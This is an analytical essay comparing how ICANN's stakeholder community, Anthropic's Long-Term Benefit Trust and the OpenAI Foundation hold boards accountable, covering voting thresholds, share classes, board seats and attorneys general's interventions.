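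Three panelists hear each case. They should come from a standing panel of at least seven legal experts, whom the stakeholder groups nominate and the board confirms. ICANN and the claimant each choose one panelist, and those two choose the third. If there is no standing panel, the parties choose qualified people from elsewhere. The panelists examine the facts afresh, but they may not replace the board's reasonable business judgments with their own.

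A panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules, and an emergency panelist can order ICANN to pause a decision while the case is pending. In 2010, a panel in a dispute over .xxx, a domain for pornography, ruled that such findings were only advisory. Since 2016, they have been final and binding. The board may still publicly reject a finding, but the winner can then ask a court to enforce it. If the Empowered Community wins, the board has 30 days to comply.

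But a binding finding does not always give the claimant what it wanted. In 2021 a panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws in handling an auction for the .web domain. ICANN had failed to decide whether the winning bidder broke the auction rules by taking money from Verisign, the company that runs .com. The runner-up, Afilias, had asked the panel to disqualify the winner and give Afilias the domain. The panel instead required ICANN's board to decide for itself, and in 2023 the board sided with the winner.

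Cost is another limit. ICANN pays to administer each case, but claimants usually pay their own lawyers. That is much easier for a company fighting over a valuable domain than for an individual user. When the Empowered Community brings a case, ICANN has to pay for both sides.

### What the community has used

The Empowered Community has regularly used its power to approve changes. It first did so in 2017, when the board wanted a new committee to handle requests for reconsideration (Kevin Murphy, *ICANN's Empowered Community to get its first test-drive after appeals panel vote*, 2017). The change needed community approval because it affected a Fundamental Bylaw. The current bylaws include the new committee. The community approved further amendments in 2023 and July 2026, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*. In 2026, four members voted in favor and the GAC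 abstained.

The community exercised power through these approvals, since the amendments would have failed without them. Approval was easy because the board had consulted the groups beforehand. The community has never rejected a budget, removed a director or recalled the board.

The ALAC has twice tried to challenge the board, both times over delays to a review of ICANN's accountability. ICANN's bylaws require this review every five years, and the last one ended in 2020. In May 2025 the board postponed the next one again because it wanted the community to reconsider the whole system of reviews first. Murphy (2025) explained in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* that many participants are volunteers with day jobs who already spend a great deal of time on ICANN's internal procedures.

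In June 2025 the ALAC asked the other members to join a request for reconsideration, the first such petition since 2016. The petition needed one supporter within 21 days to reach a public forum but received none, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice* (2025). Murphy's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (2025) reports that the ccNSO objected. According to BTW Media, it shared the ALAC's concern about delays but thought a pause was sensible.

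In May 2026 the board then approved an amendment to the bylaw it had not been meeting, so that the reviews could remain suspended. ALAC calculated in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next accountability review might not produce recommendations until September 2029, nine years after the last. When it asked the other members for support, ALAC (2026) argued that it might be better for ICANN to remain in breach of its bylaws than to sidestep them this way.

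The petition again needed only one supporter. The ASO replied that it had asked the regional address communities for their views and that nobody had written in favor (ASO 2026). The ccNSO also declined, and the petition expired on June 9. In its notice, the ALAC had complained that the other members dismissed its 2025 petition without explanation. That complaint was unfair to the ccNSO, which had published its reasons.

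Both episodes suggest that the 2016 reforms do not bind the board tightly. The board missed a deadline in its own bylaws and then amended them, and the body meant to enforce those bylaws did not stop it. The ALAC failed at the lowest threshold because no other group wanted the remedy it proposed, so the higher thresholds did not directly stop it. The ALAC might have brought its own independent review case, but it would have had to prove that the delay harmed it.

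### The sale of .org

The most serious public fight over an ICANN decision since 2016 concerned the .org domain, which many nonprofits use. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's development, agreed to sell the nonprofit registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Earlier that year ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices from its contract with the registry, although most of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed this. Many nonprofits feared that a for-profit owner would raise prices or give in to demands to censor them.

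The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The Empowered Community had no vote on whether ICANN should give it. The community can block a sale of ICANN's own assets, but .org was not one of them. Its members could seek information, challenge a decision afterwards or threaten to remove directors.

The ASO came close to making such a threat on December 31, 2019, when it asked to inspect ICANN's records to find out whether it might need to use its community powers over the deal. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* reports this request and ICANN's refusal of calls for more disclosure.

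Nonprofits campaigned against the sale and protested outside ICANN's Los Angeles headquarters. Ethos tried to reassure them by promising to limit price increases for several years and to create a "stewardship council" that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and user data. Critics doubted that the council would be independent of the registry.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more power than the protesters because his office supervises nonprofits in the state. In January 2020 he asked ICANN for documents about the sale. On April 15 he urged ICANN to reject it and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect nonprofits. Attorneys general later played a similar role at OpenAI.

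The board refused consent on April 30. It objected that a nonprofit registry would become a business answering to investors, that the deal would leave the registry with $360 million of debt, and that Ethos had no adequate plan to protect the people who use .org.

The protesters probably deserve credit for making the sale a public issue and for finding many of its weaknesses. But protest alone had not stopped ICANN from removing the price limits a year earlier. The most obvious difference between the two cases is the attorney general's intervention, and the board acted only fifteen days after his second letter. The directors may already have been leaning towards refusing the sale, since the debt was a good reason in itself. Still, the .org case is better evidence that a public official can restrain ICANN than that the Empowered Community can, because the community had threatened only to read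 the files and consider its options.

### Insiders and unused powers

Critics of the 2016 settlement argue that it moved power from one set of insiders to another. ICANN gets most of its money from fees paid by registries and registrars, which also have seats in the GNSO. People also move between ICANN and the industry. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive when the accountability talks began, later advised Ethos on its bid for .org. The ALAC is supposed to balance these interests by representing internet users, who it says number more than six billion. Very few of those users have heard of the ALAC, and none can vote directly in the Empowered Community.

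The ALAC also accused ICANN of neglecting the reviews because it was focused on a new round of domain endings that should bring in substantial revenue. This motive is hard to prove. But many companies in the GNSO could profit from the same expansion, so they had little reason to challenge ICANN over the overdue reviews.

The high thresholds are partly meant to prevent a single faction from capturing ICANN. A registry lobby that dominated the GNSO could not recall the board on its own, because it would also have to persuade three other groups with quite different interests. The thresholds give less protection when all the groups are comfortable with the board and the people who lose out are not represented.

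NTIA hoped that the community would rarely, if ever, need its new powers, and defenders of the system can argue that an unused power may still work. A board that knows it can be dismissed may consult more widely and drop bad ideas before anyone files a petition. As BTW Media points out, the record fits this explanation, but it also fits the theory that the powers are too difficult to use. The ASO's request over .org is one of the few public signs that a group was considering using them, but the attorney general's involvement makes it impossible to tell whether the request influenced the board.

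The threat of recall deters the board only if directors believe that the groups might act together. Two petitions have now failed to attract a single supporter, so directors have little reason to fear a recall over late reviews or poor explanations. They would have much more reason to fear one if they took bribes or tried to abolish the community's powers, because either would threaten several groups at once.

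BTW Media suggests holding a public hearing before a petition needs its second supporter, so the other groups could hear the case before deciding whether to support the petition. This would not change the final thresholds and would cost little. But the Empowered Community cannot propose bylaw amendments, so the board would have to propose this one.

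## What does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust control, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It could in principle replace most of the board much faster than ICANN's stakeholder groups could recall theirs, because the trust has only five seats, while ICANN's groups need four large organizations to agree. But the trust has no direct power over what the company does, and other people can change or end its powers. The group that can do so probably changed in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and its co-founders received a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

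### The 2023 design

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, at the end of its Series C investment round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The stock lets the trust elect directors but gives it no claim on profits.

The trust gained the power to elect directors in stages. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, worked out the timetable from the company's charter, which he had obtained from the state of Delaware. The board then had five seats, of which the trust could fill two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Holders of common stock elected one of the remaining two directors, and holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected the other.

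Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. They therefore gain nothing directly when its valuation rises, which removes the most obvious way to buy the kind of release Schelling described.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees after a search that took about a year. They included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The trustees now choose new members themselves, though they consult the company.

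Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of some major actions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The trustees can't veto either, but the notice gives them time to act through the directors they elect.

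A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, though the trustees and the company can make most changes by agreement. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included these "failsafe" provisions from the start because it wanted to be able to fix the trust. It said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, since the company would by then have more experience with the design and more would be at stake.

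### How large a supermajority?

When Anthropic announced the trust, it did not say how large a shareholder vote would be needed to abolish it. In May 2024 Stein-Perlman argued in a post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, they could abolish the trust the first time it cost them money, and trustees who knew this might never make a decision that did.

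The charter answered part of his question. Under the thresholds that applied by late 2025, shareholders could approve a change to the trust's stock in either of two ways:

- holders of 75% of the co-founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock all agreed; or
- holders of 85% of all the votes that shareholders can cast on general matters agreed, leaving out the trust's own.

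The co-founders could veto the first route if holders of more than a quarter of their shares opposed it. The Series A investors also had a veto. They had bought their shares in 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work. The second route did not mention the co-founders, but any group with more than 15% of the votes could block it.

These numbers are better for the trust than Stein-Perlman had feared. He also thought the charter's other protections for Class T looked consistent with a company really trying to give the trust some independence. Finding nothing bad in the document made him slightly more positive, but he said all his concerns still stood in some form. One of them is now much weaker, because Amazon and Google turned out to hold only non-voting stock and so could not have voted to end the trust, however much of the company they owned.

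What the 75% and 85% votes allow is less clear. In the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. One clause converts Class T into ordinary stock, but it requires both the trust's consent and a supermajority. On that reading, the supermajority protects the trust by adding a hurdle even when the trustees agree.

Delaware law supports the same conclusion. A charter amendment has to start with a board resolution, and the holders of a class of stock ordinarily get their own vote on an amendment that would damage its special rights. The trust is the only holder of Class T stock. loops therefore concluded that the mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees. For example, the agreement might require them to consent when enough shareholders demand it. Anthropic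 had not published the agreement, and its shareholder threshold could differ from the one in the charter.

Anthropic had described the override, so it clearly existed. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that presented it as the key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's model as the better one. There is a reasonable case for this view, because an investor with no lawful way to end a failing trust may try to get around it or refuse to invest. But if shareholders can end the trust whenever enough of them agree, the trustees can defy some shareholders but not a nearly unanimous group of them.

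### Getting to a majority

The trust was slow to use its power over the board. The dates below are those on which directors joined.

| Director | Background | Joined | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of Confluent, a data company | May 2024 | Resigned May 22, 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | On the board |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | February 2026 | On the board |
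| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | April 14, 2026 | On the board |

When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had elected him. Because the other seats were already taken, loops inferred that the trust had.

The trust gained the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024, but six months later only two of its choices, Kreps and Hastings, had joined the board. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Shareholders had only two seats by then, so one of the Amodeis apparently held a seat that the trust could have filled. The trustees may have been happy with that, but outsiders who had heard that the trust could choose most of the board might have assumed that it already had.

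In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of the board's seven directors. Its directors held a majority from April, when Narasimhan joined, until Kreps resigned a little over five weeks later. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

The seat was still empty on October 7, four and a half months later. During that time Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company also asked its shareholders to approve special shares for the co-founders. The vacancy was probably hardest to excuse during those months, because the company was redesigning the system the trustees were supposed to balance. Nobody else had taken away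 the trustees' majority, and they could have restored it by electing one person.

### Who the trustees are

The trust has also had vacancies, and only four of its five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its public prospectus in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the original five. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served less than six months when the company listed.

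The four trustees are distinguished people whose reputations do not depend on Anthropic. But Anthropic describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, and none of the four is known mainly for work on that subject, as Christiano was. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI companies, made a similar criticism in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), saying that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. This matters most when the trustees disagree with management about a technical risk, since they would have to rely on outside advisers or the company's own staff.

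The existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, based on the final prospectus, that they must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Terms still last one year, with no limit on how many a trustee can serve. A trustee who wants to stay therefore needs the approval of colleagues every year, but not the company's. Meta, by contrast, can dismiss the trustees who manage the Oversight Board's money during certain periods of their terms.

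Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. Anthropic's public description of the trust does not include the amount they are paid, which could also give them a financial interest in the company if it were large.

### The shares after the listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, with five classes of common stock. The table is based on the company's description in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which matches the figures Zinner took from the final prospectus.

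| Class | Main holders | Share of general votes | Special power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% | None | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |
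| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | None | Yes |

The trust used to hold 1,000 Class T shares. In September Anthropic merged them into one, which made no difference to its power.

Shareholders use their general votes to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The co-founders' Class F shares carry 50.1% of those votes, so the co-founders can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. That percentage stays the same however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. Because of this majority, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the usual rule that most directors must be independent.

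Founder control of this general kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. Anthropic is unusual because its co-founders control the shareholder vote while a separate body elects most of the board.

The members of the co-founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, though Anthropic has also called him a co-founder. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was still fair to call him one.

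The seven co-founders have to agree by majority on how to vote the Class F shares. If they can't, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide the outcome. For example, if the Class A votes are 60% for a proposal and 40% against, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes with 60% overall.

Class F ends if the number of co-founders still at the company, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days, regardless of how much stock they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg points out that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. The trust's share has no end date. If Class F lapsed, Class A shareholders would elect the other three directors, and the trust would still elect its four.

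After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. Both companies' holdings were entirely in Class N shares, which generally become Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Such sales would divide the same 49.9% of the vote among more voters.

### What the trust can do with its directors

If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought too dangerous, they could not forbid the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trustees could give advice and speak to the directors they had elected. If those directors refused to act, the trustees could remove them and elect others. A majority of the new board could then order a delay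 or replace the chief executive.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trust can do so only indirectly, through the directors it chooses, and that may take too long if the company plans to release a model next week. The directors owe their duties to the company and would have to use their own judgment, so the trustees can choose directors who share their concerns but cannot tell them how to vote.

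A chart in Zinner's article notes that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board requires an additional approval. If someone else could withhold that approval, the trust could be sure of filling only three seats, one short of a majority. If the chief executive kept the right to break ties after the listing, management could also win tied votes for as long as the seat that was vacant in 2026 stayed empty.

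The co-founders can't use their stake to remove the trust's directors, because only holders of Class T stock can vote on them. But a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the co-founders' stake lets them block one, and the trust-elected directors could also block one if they vote together.

### Can the co-founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the co-founders need only their employees' consent to overrule the body meant to restrain them.

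The old rules do not give them that power. The first of the two routes required separate votes by holders of Series A and other preferred stock. None of the five classes is preferred stock, so that route cannot have survived in its old form. The 85% route could have survived, though it is unclear whether Anthropic kept that number for the listed company. The old wording excluded only the trust's votes and non-voting preferred stock from the calculation, so Class F would count if that wording still applied.

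The co-founders would start with 50.1% of all general votes and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, which has the other 49.9%. They would therefore need the support of about 70% of Class A shares (34.9 ÷ 49.9).

The co-founders themselves own some of those shares, about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of around 17 billion. At least a third of these are Class N shares, held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. That leaves at most about 11.4 billion Class A shares, so the co-founders own at least roughly 15% of them.

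The next table uses that estimate to show how much support the co-founders would need under different thresholds, assuming every outstanding share counts, as it did under the old rule.

| Threshold for an override | Share of all Class A needed | Share of other people's Class A needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% | About 21% |
| 75% | 50% | About 41% |
| 85% | 70% | About 65% |

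An 85% threshold would be hard to reach because small investors often don't vote, and an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. For the co-founders and employees to reach it without outside investors, employees would have to own about 55% of all Class A shares, which is very unlikely in a company with so many outside investors. If the threshold were two-thirds, an alliance with a few large funds might be enough.

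The listing also changed the override, as the table shows. Whatever the threshold, the other shareholders cannot reach it in a general vote unless Class F joins them, because they have only 49.9%. In 2023 the failsafe looked like a way for investors to rescue the company from its trustees. If it still works by general vote, investors can use it only with the co-founders' agreement. That protects the trust from impatient public shareholders as long as the co-founders support it, but it also makes an attack on the trust most likely to succeed if the co-founders lead it.

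So if Mowshowitz is right, the employees' power must come from Class E and not from the ordinary shares they own. This is plausible. Anthropic gives Class E a vote only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". Anthropic would have little reason to create a separate class of stock for employees, and exclude the co-founders from it, unless the employees' consent mattered to something important. The trust's powers are an obvious candidate. A rule that allowed changes to the trust when both Class F and Class E approved would produce the result Mowshowitz describes.

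Mowshowitz's conclusion holds only if the employees' vote on protections can replace the trustees' consent. If changing the trust required the employees' approval as well as a large shareholder majority and the trustees' consent, Class E would make the trust harder to overrule.

Even then, the co-founders might need support from the board. If they amended the charter while all seven board seats were full, at least one director elected by the trust would have to support the amendment. They might not need that director's support if they made the change through the trust agreement instead.

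Employees might not side with the co-founders, because many joined Anthropic for its safety mission and might refuse to weaken the trust. But they work for the people who would be asking for their votes, and many own stock that could lose value if the trust slowed the company down. The trustees have neither conflict, and Anthropic kept them from owning its stock to avoid such conflicts.

### Secret agreements and a short public record

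Two documents would settle much of this argument: the trust agreement and a voting agreement to which the charter implies the trust is a party. As of October 7, 2026, Anthropic had published neither. As loops noted, the voting agreement might even bind the trust to elect directors in certain ways. If so, the trust's majority would give it less power than it appears to, and outsiders would have no way to know.

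loops argued that Anthropic should publish both, because its stated purpose is to benefit humanity and the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable AI. That seems right. A company may have good reasons to keep some terms of its deals with investors private, but those reasons hardly apply to the clause that explains how to abolish the trust. Anthropic lets everyone see that it has bound itself while keeping back some of the terms on which it could be released. The same secrecy makes it harder to tell who could sue if the trustees neglected their duties.

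The trust has elected directors and replaced its own members, but it has not publicly removed a director or opposed a decision by the company. The trustees and the directors they elected may have influenced decisions privately. ICANN's groups file their petitions in public, so outsiders can see when they try to use their powers and fail. If an Anthropic trustee raised an objection and then dropped it, there would be no such public record.

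*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who can say no when profit and responsible development conflict. Formally, four directors elected by the trust can, but they would have to consider the company's bills as well as its votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, and that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Some of its suppliers are also shareholders. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. The listing and the private share sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs, enough to cover the first year of those payments, so the directors could probably afford to delay a model in 2027. A delay in later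 years could be much harder to pay for.

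## What does OpenAI's foundation control, and who holds it to its promises?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, and one of its committees can stop the company from releasing a model. Anthropic's trust elects only four of seven directors and cannot block a release. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. If they neglect that job, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are best placed to take them to court.

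### A charity with a business underneath

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) makes it a non-stock corporation, so it has no shareholders who could vote out its directors. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.

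In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for larger projects. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above it. The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed. Microsoft, a longtime backer, had rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI.

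OpenAI's nonprofit had very strong legal control, because its directors had authority over the whole business. But the business depended on employees and money that could go elsewhere.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

The directors used their strongest power on November 17, 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody had the legal authority to overrule them. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

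Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board. The staff's threat was probably more serious, because the directors could not have served their mission by holding firm. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly any employees, and Microsoft would have employed most of the people who could build the same technology, with no nonprofit above them.

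The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman are still in dispute. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the directors did not trust Altman to lead a safe OpenAI. The two accounts overlap, since directors can't oversee safety if they doubt what the chief executive tells them. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. They might have kept more of the staff's support if they had explained this in detail in 2023, though many employees also had a financial interest in the company's success.

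Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors who cared most about safety left, and prominent safety researchers eventually followed. This account of events is hard to dispute. But firing a popular chief executive is about the most disruptive thing a board can do. Using a power to delay a single model would give employees much less reason to revolt.

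### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI started planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Under the proposal it announced on December 27, a new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on October 9 in response to news of the plan.

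Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI safety advocates and former OpenAI employees, opposed the plan. In *An Open Letter*, it argued that OpenAI's mission had never been to build AGI, only to make sure that AGI benefited everyone. The campaign believed nonprofit control was so important to that mission that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. Public Citizen, a consumer group, was more doubtful that this control still meant much. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

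On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the central part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit's board made this decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The officials probably deserve most of the credit, since the board had announced the opposite plan less than five months earlier, and Jennings and Bonta could ask a court to stop it.

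Not For Private Gain objected that control alone was not enough. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the old operating agreement had put the mission first. The attorneys general partly addressed this objection in negotiating the final terms. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025.

The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

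| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
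| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers in the first row |
| Promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI and help it instead | Yes | Not mentioned | In OpenAI's published charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

### Shares and votes

When the deal closed, the foundation owned 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft owned about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation's stake has probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the foundation now owns about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion.

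The foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion at closing, so it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the foundation to receive those shares, even if the company issued no new shares in the meantime. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed when the public may need caution. The foundation's ordinary shares create a milder version of the same problem, since a long delay to an important model could make the foundation poorer.

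The foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of voting shares, Class N, which only the foundation holds. These shares let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time, regardless of how much of the company it owns.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can help remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's description of the company's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote, removing a director against the foundation's wishes when the deal closed would have required the support of about 90% of all the other shares, which would have been impossible without Microsoft. With the foundation's stake now estimated at 22.3%, the figure is about 86%. The foundation would also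 choose the replacements, so the other shareholders could remove a few directors but would find it very hard to take over the board.

OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval for certain other decisions, such as changing its mission, selling the company or weakening the Class N shares. These rights appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement in which Bonta set out his conditions. The rights last only while the foundation holds its Class N shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The foundation is therefore like a third party in Schelling's example who can release the buyer from his bet at any time. How well these rights restrain the company depends largely on how separate the foundation's directors are from it.

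### Nine people on both boards

The foundation and OpenAI Group are not very separate. In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and nine of them, including Altman, were also directors of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer and receives the same information as its directors.

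OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". Foundation directors who never saw the company's plans would indeed be slow and badly informed, but Kolter's arrangement already solves that problem without making him responsible for the company's profits.

Business ties add to the difficulty. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The attorneys general required a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but let its board judge whether outside interests could compromise a director's independence. They also required directors on both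 boards to take yearly training on their separate duties. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The conditions gave the foundation one year to have a second director who does not serve on the company's board. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the foundation's board. Christiano, who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a meaningful risk that AI would escape human control in the very near term, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

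Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the condition, which requires only that two foundation directors not sit on the company's board. California's version requires a "current" foundation director to serve only on the foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. Bonta may well not insist that "current" means current at signing. But appointing a newcomer meant that none of the nine directors who sit on both boards had to give up a seat.

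### The power to stop a release

The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. They can balance the two on other matters.

The Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. California's conditions required the company and the foundation to sign a contract that in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security decisions.

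Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that some of its researchers think could help criminals break into hospital networks. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. Kolter's committee can ask for more evidence or block the release. If the company released the model anyway, the foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, but most of the people voting on whether to replace the directors are company directors themselves.

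Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is much better evidence of the committee's control than a list of its legal powers, although the public doesn't know when the delays happened or what the committee was worried about.

The exact limits of the power are also unknown, because they depend on the contract and on a September 2024 board resolution, and OpenAI has published neither. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also regrets that the rule against considering profit does not explicitly cover lobbying. If OpenAI reads "safety and security" narrowly, it can weigh shareholders' interests in many decisions that affect the public.

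Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation had no chief executive either. It can fix this, because the company must give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree about what those are.

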